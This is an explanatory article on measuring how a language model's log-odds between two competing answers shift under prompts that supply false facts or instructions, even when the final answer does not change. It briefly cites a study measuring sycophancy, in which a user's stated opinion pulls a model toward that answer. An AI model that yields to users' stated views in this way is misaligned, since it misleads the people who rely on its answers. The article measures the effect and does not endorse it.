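# Measuring shifts in a language model's preference between two answers when its final answer stays the same

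## Tokens, logits and the choice between two answers

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A program produces a reply by picking one piece, adding it to the text and running the model again. Suppose someone asks such a model for the official language of France. Its training text often paired France with French, and with nothing else in the prompt the model answers "French". Now suppose the prompt also includes a false statement that the official language of France is English, and an instruction to answer from the text supplied. The model may still answer "French", even though the probability of "English" at that place in the reply has risen from almost zero to just below that of "French". Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can measure that increase.

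Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded this case in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, using a version of Llama 2, a 2023 model that newer ones have since overtaken. Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) returned to it in *PromptCD*. The actual question was slightly less direct, asking for the official language of the country of Marcellin Champagnat, a French priest. "French" stayed in first place, although "English" had moved up to second.

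The parametric answer is the one a model gives from what it learned in training, without supplied text. It is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The contextual answer is the one that text in the prompt states or implies. *DisentQA* (Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues, 2022) set the two against each other by altering passages. For a question asking which country borders both Belarus and Romania, the researchers took a passage that begins by listing Ukraine's neighbours and replaced "Ukraine" with "Brazil". The contextual answer became Brazil, while the parametric answer stayed Ukraine. A T5-family model that they had trained only on unaltered passages gave the answer in the passage 79% of the time when the passage was genuine and 67% when it was altered.

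A parametric answer can be false, and it can also change with the passage, though by definition the passage should make no difference. Aharoni and colleagues also trained models to give both answers at once. When asked about "the guy" on a television show, one such model gave Scott Disick as its parametric answer when it was shown the genuine passage and Kanye West when it was shown an altered one.

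An experimenter has to ask the question more than once to see the competition between the two answers. A prompting condition is one version of the prompt in a comparison where the question stays the same. In the French example, one condition might contain only the question, another might add the false statement, and a third might add both the statement and an instruction to ignore it.

### Tokens and the point where two answers part

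A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. The program that splits text into tokens, called a tokenizer, uses a fixed vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 entries for systems in real use. The most common way to build the vocabulary starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. Frequent words therefore become single tokens, while rare words remain in pieces.

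The way text is split into tokens affects how two answers can be compared. Most English words form one token together with the space in front of them, so "French" after a space and "French" at the start of a line can be different entries in the vocabulary, each with its own probability. Capital letters also matter. Jurafsky and Martin found that the tokenizer of GPT-4o (2024) treats "anyhow" after a space as one token and "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence as two. Other languages need more tokens per word than English. A 16-word Spanish sentence from a recipe took 33 tokens, with "hondo" (deep) split into "h" and "ondo", while its 14-word English translation took 18. Two Spanish answers may therefore first differ at a fragment that means nothing by itself.

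The divergence token is the first token at which two competing answers differ. If "French" and "English" are single tokens, they diverge at the first token. "United States" and "United Kingdom" share their first token and diverge at the second. In *PromptCD*, Bi and colleagues call this the discriminative token and use a search algorithm to find it.

The divergence token is a good place to compare the two answers because it is the only position where they continue the same text with different tokens. A model computes each probability from all the text before it, including the tokens already in the reply. Before the divergence token, the answers share their wording, so a high probability for "United" favours neither country. After "Kingdom", the next probabilities depend on that choice, so they can't be used to compare the two answers from a common starting point.

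### From logits to probabilities

At every position the model produces one number for each token in its vocabulary. This raw score is the logit, and it can be positive or negative and of any size. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Writing $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ for its probability,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718 and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a worked example by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

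Logits have no fixed zero. Take an invented vocabulary of three tokens and add 10 to every logit:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit plus 10 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2 | 66.5% | 12 | 66.5% |
| English | 1 | 24.5% | 11 | 24.5% |
| Spanish | 0 | 9.0% | 10 | 9.0% |

Adding 10 to every logit multiplies each exponential, and so their sum in the denominator, by $e^{10}$, or roughly 22,000. The factors cancel, so the probabilities stay the same. We therefore can't tell whether a logit of 12 for "French" means a firmer answer than a logit of 2 without knowing the other logits.

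A token's probability can also change while its logit stays the same. If we return to the original logits and raise only "English", from 1 to 2, "French" and "English" each have a probability of 46.8% and "Spanish" has 6.3%. The probability of "French" has dropped by about 20 percentage points, even though its logit has not changed, because the denominator grew.

A token's rank is its position when all tokens in the vocabulary are sorted from most to least probable, with the most probable at rank 1. The softmax preserves order, so sorting by logit gives the same ranks. Rank doesn't show how far apart the probabilities are, since the second-ranked token may be almost as probable as the first or thousands of times less probable.

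A decoding rule uses the probabilities to choose each token the model writes. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so it gives the same reply whenever the probabilities are the same. Jurafsky and Martin note that such text tends to be generic and repetitive, which is why most systems use sampling, drawing the next token at random in proportion to its probability. With the probabilities in the table, greedy decoding writes "French" every time, and sampling writes "English" about one time in four.

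Many systems adjust sampling by dividing all the logits by a number, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. Lower temperatures give the most likely token a higher probability. In the four-word example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, where sampling is nearly the same as greedy decoding. At temperature 10 its probability is 0.27, slightly above an even share of 0.25.

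### Log-odds

For a contest between two answers, most of this distribution is beside the point. What matters is how the probability of one token compares with that of the other. Let A and B be the two tokens and let $S$ be the sum in the softmax denominator. Then

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \ln\frac{e^{z_A}/S}{e^{z_B}/S} = \ln e^{z_A - z_B} = z_A - z_B$$

The ratio $p_A/p_B$ is the odds of A against B, and its natural logarithm is the log-odds. $S$ cancels in the ratio, so the log-odds equal the logit of A minus the logit of B. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves this difference unchanged. *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (2025), which analyzes the much older model GPT-2 in the language of physics, cites this invariance as one of its reasons for comparing tokens by their logit difference.

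Changes to the logits of other tokens also leave the log-odds between the two answers unchanged. If the logit of "Spanish" rises from 0 to 3 in the original three-token example and the other two logits stay the same, "French" falls from 66.5% to 24.5% and loses first place, while "English" falls from 24.5% to 9.0%. The log-odds of "French" over "English" stay at 1. Ignoring such a large change seems right when the question is how these two answers compare with each other, provided that one also tracks their combined probability.

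The unit of log-odds in natural logarithms is the nat. Each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. To turn log-odds of $L$ nats into a two-way percentage, the share that A would have if A and B were the only tokens, one computes $1/(1+e^{-L})$:

| Log-odds of A over B | Odds | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 nat | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
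| 3 nats | 20 to 1 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| 7 nats | 1,097 to 1 | 99.91% | 0.09% |

A negative value swaps the two shares, so A has 4.7% at −3 nats. Going from 0 to 1 nat raises A's share by 23 points, but going from 3 to 7 nats raises it by less than 5.

This uneven conversion is the main argument for working in log-odds. Near 0% or 100%, a large change in the model's scores barely changes the percentages. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama 2, gives the example of a token whose probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. That is less than one percentage point, but it requires the token's logit to increase by 9.22 with all other logits unchanged. (The log-odds in this example compare the token with the rest of the vocabulary, rather than with one rival.) The logarithm of the probability changes by only 0.01 nats, so using it alone does not help near 100%.

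The same problem occurs at low probabilities. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which examines moral judgements in language models, reports that the probability of "Acceptable" was below 10% in 59% of its test items. In that range, a rise from 0.1% to 1% is only 0.9 percentage points, but it changes the log-odds by 2.3 nats. The study adds up the probabilities of four approving tokens ("Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes"), does the same for four disapproving ones, and takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two sums. With several tokens on each side, the result is no longer the difference between two logits, but the softmax denominator still cancels.

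Log-odds can mislead in the opposite direction. A move from 7 nats to 12 is a large change in the scores, but someone who samples a few hundred replies would probably never notice it. Halving the temperature doubles every logit difference, so log-odds are comparable only at the same temperature, normally 1.

### What "preference" means

Under a given prompting condition, a model prefers answer A to answer B if A's token has the higher probability at the divergence token, and the log-odds give the size of the preference. "Preference" here means only a relative probability of output, and implies nothing about whether the model wants or believes anything. In the training of language models, the word often refers instead to the preferences of people. Developers show a model pairs of replies that human judges have marked as accepted or rejected, and train it to produce the accepted kind.

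A model can have a preference in this sense between two answers that it almost never gives. If "French" has a probability of 0.2% and "English" 0.1%, the model prefers "French" by 0.69 nats, but sampling will produce a different token 99.7% of the time. Such cases can be identified by their low pair mass, which is the total probability of the two tracked tokens.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, make nearly the same division. They study interventions that alter a model's weights or internal activity, and they measure preference as the log-odds between two complete answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. From the total probability of the pair they compute a separate quantity, "utility", meant to capture whether the model can still produce a coherent and relevant reply. They define preference as the model's "internal inclination" toward a concept,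 but the formula only compares the probabilities of two texts. To interpret that comparison as an inclination, they assume that preference and utility are independent for any given question, so that the same utility factor applies to both answers and cancels. If one review is clumsier, the assumption fails and part of the measured "inclination" reflects style.

Researchers describe the French example in similar language. In *PromptCD*, Bi and colleagues describe the higher scores of context-based answers as a "willingness" to be faithful to the supplied text, but several mechanisms could have raised those scores. For example, the prompt now contains the word "English", which might make "English" a more likely next token regardless of what the surrounding sentence says. Aharoni and colleagues are more cautious, conceding in a footnote that "knowledge" may be an anthropomorphic term for what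 a token-predicting network has, but keeping it because they find the abstraction useful. "Preference" may also be anthropomorphic, but it is a useful short name for a ratio of two probabilities.

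## Why an unchanged answer or accuracy score can hide a shift

Researchers often judge whether a new prompt or a compressed copy of a model makes a difference by comparing answers before and after. If the percentage of correct answers is unchanged, every answer may have stayed the same, or as many answers may have become right as became wrong. Comparing the answers question by question shows which happened. If the answers are all the same, detecting a shift in the model's preferences requires its probabilities or a large number of sampled replies.

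### Greedy decoding as a threshold

Suppose two answers, A and B, share all the probability at the divergence token. In one prompting condition, A has 99% and B has 1%, so the log-odds of A over B are ln(99/1), or 4.60 nats. In another, A has 55% and B has 45%, which gives 0.20 nats. Greedy decoding selects A in both conditions, even though the two answers are nearly tied in the second.

Greedy decoding uses only the sign of the log-odds. If $L$ is the log-odds of A over B in the first condition and $\Delta$ is the shift, the answer changes from A to B when

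$$L + \Delta < 0$$

The shift must therefore point toward B and be larger than A's original lead. (With a full vocabulary, a third token could also overtake both.) Some invented values show how loosely the size of a shift and a change of answer are connected:

| Log-odds before | Shift | Log-odds after | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.60 | −4.40 | 0.20 | A, as before |
| 4.60 | +3.00 | 7.60 | A, as before |
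| 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 | changes to B |

The smallest shift in the table is the only one that changes the answer. Counting changed answers can therefore exaggerate an effect as well as miss one. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect yes-or-no judgements, considers whether its changed answers came from small shifts across the threshold. In a model with a baseline probability of 0.13 for "Yes", the upward shift was spread across 21 code-review items. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, showed the same pattern. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) adds a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, then records the change in B's log-odds and, separately, whether the top-ranked option changed.

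*MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, reports how far the original answer's probability moved when the final answer stayed the same. In its specialised decision models, the average movement was 2.9 percentage points when the option labels changed and 9.0 points when the input included a conflicting description. Depending on the change, the probability moved by at least 10 points in 7% to 32% of comparisons for these models, and in 21% to 51% for the general backbone models. The averages ignore direction, so they include random movement along with any systematic effect.

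A second study of image models, *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026), examined quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model, 9,000 yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures. They measured how far quantization moved the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores, as a fraction of the movement caused by replacing the picture's internal representation with a fixed average. The mean fraction was 0.009 with 8-bit weights and 0.076 with 4-bit weights, so 4-bit quantization moved the gap, on average, nearly 8% of the way toward its value without a usable picture. Yet accuracy was 86.07% at 8 bits and 85.92% at 4 bits, and only 265 answers at 4 bits differed from those of the 16-bit original. The fraction has no confidence interval, and it depends on the replacement. With a plain gray picture as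 the reference, it ranged from −0.042 to 0.004.

Earlier research on model size also argued that thresholds distort measurements. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which seemed absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, found that more than 92% of the annotated cases of these abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved one of two scores. One of these gives 1 point if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The probability of the correct option can therefore rise smoothly as models get larger, while the score stays at 0 until that option becomes the most probable. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the squared error of the probabilities to rescore tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared.

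*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), however, tracked models' performance on two exam benchmarks during training and found a tipping point in the probability of the correct answer as well as in accuracy. Some jumps may therefore be present in the probabilities themselves. The paper still describes accuracy on a multiple-choice question as discontinuous, and the threshold argument depends only on that.

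Steps before the threshold also lose information. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured at each step from raw probabilities to accuracy how closely scores tracked the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. That share fell to 40% when the researchers divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options, and taking the top option lowered the correlations further. Much of the loss came from including the wrong options, whose probabilities also fluctuate. Log-odds between two answers avoid the threshold but still depend on the rival answer's probability.

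### Changes that cancel in the average

Now suppose that a model answers 100 questions under two conditions and gets 70 right each time:

| | Right in condition 2 | Wrong in condition 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in condition 1 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong in condition 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy is 70% in both conditions, although 10 answers changed from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proposes reporting the share of questions answered correctly both times, which is 60% here. That share still leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another among the 20 questions answered wrongly both times.

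Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, documented this cancellation in compressed models, mostly from the older Llama 2 and Yi families. They compared six quantization schemes with the 16-bit originals on seven tasks. Accuracy differed by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, which they call "flips". Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the count by 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

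Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly balance, even though each question has several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the threshold for changing an answer. On MMLU, the largest Llama 2 model gave its top option an average lead of 0.758 in probability when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Wrong answers were therefore easier to change, and one form of 4-bit compression changed 13.2% of them, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. This explains most of the balance. If the model had started with 60 right answers out of 100, and 40% of the changed wrong answers had become right, compression would have made 3.0 right answers wrong and 2.1 wrong answers right. Accuracy would have fallen by about 1 percentage point, which many reports would call negligible.

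The same pattern appears in newer and larger collections of results. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) used published records of individual answers to make 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. In the median comparison, 12.0% of items switched between right and wrong, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but items still switched in 128 of them. The most extreme case was an MMLU subject with 198 questions, where 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 went from wrong to right. Singh notes that an exact balance is more likely to occur by chance in such a small set. The records also come from models that people chose to submit to a public leaderboard and from one vendor's releases, so they represent published evaluations better than compression in general.

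Editing the prompt produces the same cancellation as compressing the model. *perturber* (2026) changed the wording of ARC Challenge questions while keeping the answer options fixed. Swapping in easily confused words left accuracy almost unchanged on every model tested, even though around fifty of each model's answers changed.

All these flips can be seen by comparing individual answers, so they are not direct evidence of shifts beneath answers that stay the same. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) relates flips to changes in probability, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3 from 2025. At each position in a text, Felicio gave the original and the altered copy the same preceding tokens and calculated the total variation between their predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences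 in probability. Going from 99% and 1% to 55% and 45% gives a total variation of 0.44. Over many positions, the share where the top-ranked token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05.

A single question can have a total variation of 0.44 and no flip, even though flips and probability movement rise together over thousands of positions. For small shifts, the expected flip rate is roughly the density of leads near zero times the average size of the shift, divided by two. If 10% of positions fall within each nat of lead near zero and the average shift is 0.4 nats, about 2% of the top tokens change. The formula divides by two because Felicio found that compression reduces the lead about as often as it increases it. A prompt containing a false statement may shift the lead in the same direction on most questions, so the ratio found for compression may not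 hold for prompts.

### When a hidden shift matters

With sampling at temperature 1, the invented model whose probability of answer A fell from 99% to 55% will give answer B in about 1 of 100 replies under the first condition and 45 of 100 under the second. Many users would notice the difference, even though a test with greedy decoding would show none.

A smaller lead also makes the answer more likely to change the next time the prompt changes. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found that adding irrelevant context to a yes-or-no question changed the lead of "yes" over "no" roughly linearly, from $m_0$ to $am_0 + b$. With invented values of 0.8 for $a$ and −1 for $b$, a lead of 1 becomes −0.2, so the answer changes to "no", while a lead of 3 becomes 1.4, so the answer stays "yes". Across the models and benchmarks tested, answers with small leads changed most often.

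Changing the decoding method can have a similar effect. In the French example, "French" still ranked first, but by only 0.516 nats. Bi and colleagues designed their method for cases like this, where another answer nearly ranks first. It compares the scores under a prompt that encourages a behaviour with those under a prompt that discourages it, and amplifies the difference. They call these cases "latent alignment", though that label is as questionable as "willingness".

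A small lead can also help predict that an answer will change. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) sorted correctly answered French-language questions into four groups by the probability lead of the top answer. In all six models, small edits to the input turned right answers wrong most often in the group with the smallest leads. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) used the lead on the original prompt to predict which right answers would become wrong after a rewrite. In a Qwen model, the lead alone scored 0.869 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Adding measurements of the model's internal activity raised the score only to 0.907.

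These results concern the size of the lead. A shift is a warning only if it leaves the lead small, and a drop from 12 nats to 7.6 does not. The direction of a shift may also be a poor guide to what a changed answer will be. In the experiment by Saha and colleagues, compression moved the scores on average toward the model's output without a usable picture, yet the answers that changed matched that output 42.6% of the time, against 42.7% in a shuffled comparison.

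Even a changed answer may mean little when two options are nearly tied. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) reports that small numerical differences between graphics processors could change the selected answer in such cases, so the study kept only cases with a probability lead of at least 0.10. The common 16-bit number format adds to the problem because it rounds logits to increments of 0.0625 to 0.25 nats, and Felicio found exact ties for first place at a median of 1.16% of greedy decoding steps. The 0.20-nat lead in the invented example could be a single rounding increment.

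### The case for accuracy

If a system always uses greedy decoding and its prompts don't vary, a fall in answer A's probability from 99% to 55% doesn't change what users receive. Accuracy compares that output with the truth, which log-odds don't do. If A is false, the fall is an improvement, but users still receive the same wrong answer.

A model's average probability can also stay the same while its accuracy falls. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* examined answers to which Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model, gave a probability between 40% and 50%. The average probability in that range was near 46% for both the original and the heavily edited questions, but accuracy fell from 50.9% on the originals to 33.6% on the edited versions. Someone monitoring only the average probability would have missed this decline. However, different questions may fall in the range each time, so the result doesn't show that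 the same answers became less reliable.

Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the intended use closely resembles the test. They argue that flips matter more for open-ended writing, but their evidence is mixed. On a conversation test with GPT-4 as the judge, 4-bit compression lowered the largest Llama 2 model's score from 7.43 to 7.02 out of 10 but raised the middle-sized model's score from 6.52 to 6.81. They attribute such gains to noise in the judging, but that noise could equally have contributed to the losses.

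Accuracy also depends on the program that extracts the answer from the model's text. In a small test on one model, Singh scored the same replies with a different extraction program, and accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

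## Choosing the answer pairs and the prompts to compare

Measuring a shift requires two answers to track and at least two prompts to compare. If the experimenter chooses them carelessly, the result may reflect an ambiguous answer or an unintended change in the prompt. Published examples contain both problems.

### Choosing two answers

The two answers should exclude each other, as two different birth years for the same person do. One case in *PromptCD*, by Bi and colleagues, sets "Spanish" against "Arabic" as the official language of Spain. A country can have several official languages, so a model could use the supplied statement about Arabic and still give "Spanish" a high probability without contradiction.

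Both answers must also fit the question. In another row, the question is about a country's capital, but the two answers are "Europe" and "Asia". "Europe" ranked first before the prompt changed, so either the printed question is wrong or the comparison comes from a later point in the reply.

Answers with several names cause a subtler problem. One example question in *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) is which country London is in, with "England" as the parametric answer and "France" as the contextual answer. "The United Kingdom" would also be correct. If a new instruction only made the model use the formal name more often, "England" would lose probability and the log-odds would appear to shift toward "France". A token that could begin several answers causes the reverse problem. The *PromptCD* table gives "United" as the parametric answer to a question about citizenship, but "United" could begin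 "United States", "United Kingdom" or "United Arab Emirates".

The spelling of the answers also needs to be checked. The same table lists "Egnlish" as a parametric answer. This may be only a printing error, but if the program also searched for the misspelling, it could have recorded the wrong token.

The experimenter should then confirm that the model gives the parametric answer when it sees only the question. A dataset's correct answer may not be the one a particular model learned. In *Parameters vs. Context*, four models from 2023 and 2024 correctly answered only 28% to 35% of questions from one widely used collection without supplied text. Automatic scoring probably missed some right answers, but for many of the questions, the listed answer can't have been the model's parametric answer.

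This check works better with a different wording from the one used in the experiment. Otherwise the selection favours questions on which the parametric answer happened to score well under that exact wording, and that answer's lead will tend to shrink under any other prompt. The selection also limits the conclusion to facts the model knows.

Answers of similar length are easier to compare. Suppose one answer is a single token with a probability of 0.3, and the other has three tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The longer answer has the more likely first token, but its total probability is 0.6³, or about 0.22, so the shorter answer is more likely overall. Averaging the log-probabilities per token would again rank the longer answer higher.

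Finally, the answer should start at a known position in the reply. Models often put the answer inside a longer sentence. In *Context-DPO* (2024), Bi, Huang and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B passages with one false fact. The passage's answer appeared in 61.5% of the replies, but only 0.5% of replies consisted of that answer alone. A prompt that reworded the question and added instructions raised the share of answer-only replies to 54.7%. With the same approach, only 1.3% of Llama 3 8B's replies were the answer alone.

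A more dependable method is to write the beginning of the answer for the model. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) followed a question about the colour of mangoes with "They are", so that the next token would normally be a colour.

### Where the conflicting facts come from

Much of this research takes its conflicts from three datasets. MQuAKE, published in 2023, contains questions that require several steps, along with statements that change one or more of the underlying facts. In *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, Bi and colleagues give the example of a question about who is married to the British prime minister. If the prompt replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as prime minister, the answer should change from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murthy. The model has to combine the new fact with what it already knows about who Sunak is married to.

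ConFiQA, which Bi and colleagues introduced in *Context-DPO*, supplies whole passages. They collected 30,295 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and favoured people and places with popular Wikipedia pages because models were likely to know about them. GPT-4 then wrote a true passage for each selected fact, and the researchers replaced the answer, including its aliases and inflected forms, with another of the same type. They started from true passages because a model asked to write a false one might ignore or contradict the falsehood.

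ConFiQA has three parts with 6,000 questions each. The first asks single-step questions. The other two ask questions that take two to four steps, one with a single false fact in the passages and the other with every step false. In one example from the last part, the question asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore held citizenship. The passages say that Moore was American and that Željko Komšić is the American president. The dataset's two answers are Komšić and Charles III, but a model that accepts only the claim about Moore should name the real American president, whom the dataset lists as Joe Biden (now out of date). Log-odds between the two listed answers would leave out this third answer.

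The third source is Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, used with altered passages. In one passage from *Parameters vs. Context*, the capital of the Habsburg Empire is Montreal instead of Vienna. The next clause still gives Prague as the capital from 1583 to 1611, so the model could also answer "Prague".

The choice of dataset affects how well two answers cover what the model writes. The same paper reports how often replies from Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, contained each answer when the prompt included the false text:

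| Dataset | Contextual answer | Parametric answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, altered | 73.4% | 32.4% |
| ConFiQA | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MQuAKE | 32.2% | 13.0% |

The percentages for Natural Questions add up to 105.8%, so at least 5.8% of the replies contained both answers. For MQuAKE they add up to 45.2%, so at least 54.8% contained neither. Pair mass is therefore particularly important for MQuAKE.

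### Instructions to follow the text or rely on memory

In *PromptCD* (February 2026), Bi and colleagues use encouraging and discouraging prompts, which they call polarity prompts. For questions with supplied text, the positive prompt is "Please answer the question faithfully based on the provided context." The negative prompt is "Please answer the question based on your own parametric knowledge."

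Bi and colleagues tested such prompts on MQuAKE. They plotted the logits and ranks of the divergence tokens and described the results in words, without averages. Under positive prompts, the contextual answer's scores rose markedly and it ranked first much more often, while the parametric answer's scores stayed about the same or fell slightly. Under negative prompts, the parametric answer's scores tended to rise and the contextual answer's scores barely changed. They conclude that the negative prompt effectively makes the supplied text invisible to the model.

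That conclusion depends on the starting prompt, which neither the caption nor the discussion specifies. If the starting prompt contained only the question, an unchanged contextual answer would mean that the negative instruction had cancelled the effect of adding the false statement. If it already contained the statement, the same result would mean that the instruction had failed to reduce that effect, so the statement would still be influencing the model.

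### A table that combines two changes

The case table in *PromptCD* gives logits and ranks before and after a positive prompt for six questions, including the French example. This seems to be more exact evidence, but four of the six rows have the same questions, supplied statements, logits and ranks as rows in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, which Bi and colleagues published in May 2024.

In the earlier paper, the arrows between the numbers mark the change "after incorporating editing prompts". An editing prompt supplies the new fact, as in "Assume Tesla's CEO is Jack Ma". The baseline is the original question alone, so the main change was the added false fact, though wording such as "assume" is also an instruction to accept it.

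The caption in *PromptCD* attributes the change to "positive prompts carrying counterfactual information". By that description, the prompts introduced the fact and the instruction to follow the text together, so the table can't show how much the instruction contributed, including for the two rows that are new in *PromptCD*. The prompts for the four older rows may not have included the instruction at all, since the earlier paper describes only editing prompts.

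The numbers are still a useful record of what happened when the prompt included a false statement. To measure the instruction's effect, an experimenter would need a condition with the same statement but no instruction.

### Crossing the fact with the instruction

A crossed design tests every combination of two changes. Here, the false fact is absent or present, and the instruction is neutral, positive or negative, which gives six prompting conditions for each question. The table below shows invented log-odds of "English" over "French", so higher values favour the supplied text:

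| | Neutral instruction | Follow the text | Rely on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact absent | −7.0 | −6.8 | −7.3 |
| False fact present | −2.0 | −0.5 | −4.5 |

Greedy decoding would choose "French" over "English" in all six conditions. With a neutral instruction, adding the fact raises the log-odds by 5.0 nats, from −7.0 to −2.0. The instruction to follow the text adds only 0.2 nats when the fact is absent but 1.5 when it is present. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

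$$[-0.5 - (-2.0)] - [-6.8 - (-7.0)] = 1.5 - 0.2 = 1.3$$

The positive interaction means that the instruction makes the model's output depend more on the false fact. The same calculation for the instruction to rely on memory gives −2.5 − (−0.3) = −2.2 nats, so this instruction reduces the fact's effect from 5.0 to 2.8 nats.

Comparing only the question alone with the question plus both the fact and the positive instruction would show a shift of 6.5 nats, from −7.0 to −0.5. The crossed design divides this into 5.0 nats for the fact, 0.2 for the instruction and 1.3 for their interaction. The instruction adds 1.5 nats once the fact is in the prompt, so attributing all 6.5 to the instruction would overstate its effect more than fourfold.

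The interaction depends on the scale. If the positive instruction added exactly 1.5 nats whether or not the fact was present, there would be no interaction in log-odds. But in two-way percentages, the share of "English" would rise from 0.09% to 0.4% without the fact and from 12% to 38% with it. Someone working in percentages would conclude that the instruction matters much more when the fact is present. The experimenter should therefore choose the scale before looking at the results, calculate the interaction for each question and average it across questions.

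In the condition with a positive instruction but no false fact, telling the model to use "the provided context" makes little sense because there is no context, and the model may reply that the text is missing. A short sentence on an unrelated topic can serve as the context if it mentions neither answer and is about as long as the false statement.

The instructions should also resemble each other. "Use the text above, even if it conflicts with what you know" and "Use what you know, even if it conflicts with the text above" contain the same words, so a difference in log-odds between them is less likely to come from word choice. A neutral instruction can be about the same length, but it should not ask for a reply in English, since that would put the contextual answer, "English", in the prompt. Even harmless rewording shifts the log-odds somewhat, so the design also needs placebo edits to measure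 the size of these shifts.

Earlier experiments cover part of the table's bottom row, although they scored whole replies instead of log-odds. *PromptCD* (Bi and colleagues) compared ordinary prompts on ConFiQA with an "attributed" prompt, which asks for the answer according to the text. With Llama 3 8B, the share of replies containing the contextual answer rose from 54.2% to 87.8%. *Context-DPO*, also by Bi and colleagues, tried an attributed prompt with the same model, but the contextual answer's share fell from 35.8% to 25.7% on single-step questions.

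The scoring may explain part of this disagreement, because *Context-DPO* did not count replies that rejected the contextual answer or also gave the original one. In *PromptCD*, the attributed prompt also raised the parametric answer's share, from 22.4% to 37.5%, so at least a quarter of the replies must have contained both answers. The exact prompts or the questions selected could also have differed. An experimenter can't assume that an instruction whose wording seems clear will have the expected effect.

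### Controlling for copied words

The crossed design can't separate the effect of the false fact's meaning from the effect of the word "English" appearing in the prompt. The same ambiguity affects all six rows of the *PromptCD* table, because the supplied statement contains the contextual answer.

Niu and colleagues tested whether a word becomes more probable simply because it appeared earlier in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment. They placed a short text before a question and measured the probability of a word from that text as the next token. Before the question about mangoes, the text could be a related statement ("On the inside, bananas are white"), an irrelevant one ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa") or a single random word, such as "Promotion". In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, all from 2024 or earlier, the word from the text became more probable in all three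 cases. Without the text, such words usually had a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and adding it could make them 10 to 100 times more probable.

Multiplying a small probability by 10 to 100 adds about 2.3 to 4.6 nats to its log-odds against a rival whose probability stays the same. In the French example, "English" started at roughly one thousandth of the probability of "French", and the whole shift was about 6.5 nats. Copying could therefore account for a good part of the shift, although the size of the copying effect in that prompt is unknown.

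Niu and colleagues also found that meaning mattered. The increases were larger when the text was false, for example when it described bananas as green. Related text could even help the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B favoured "love" and "football" when completing a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, but it favoured "Spanish" when a statement about Russia's main language came first. Because a related sentence can move both answers, an irrelevant one is a cleaner control for copying.

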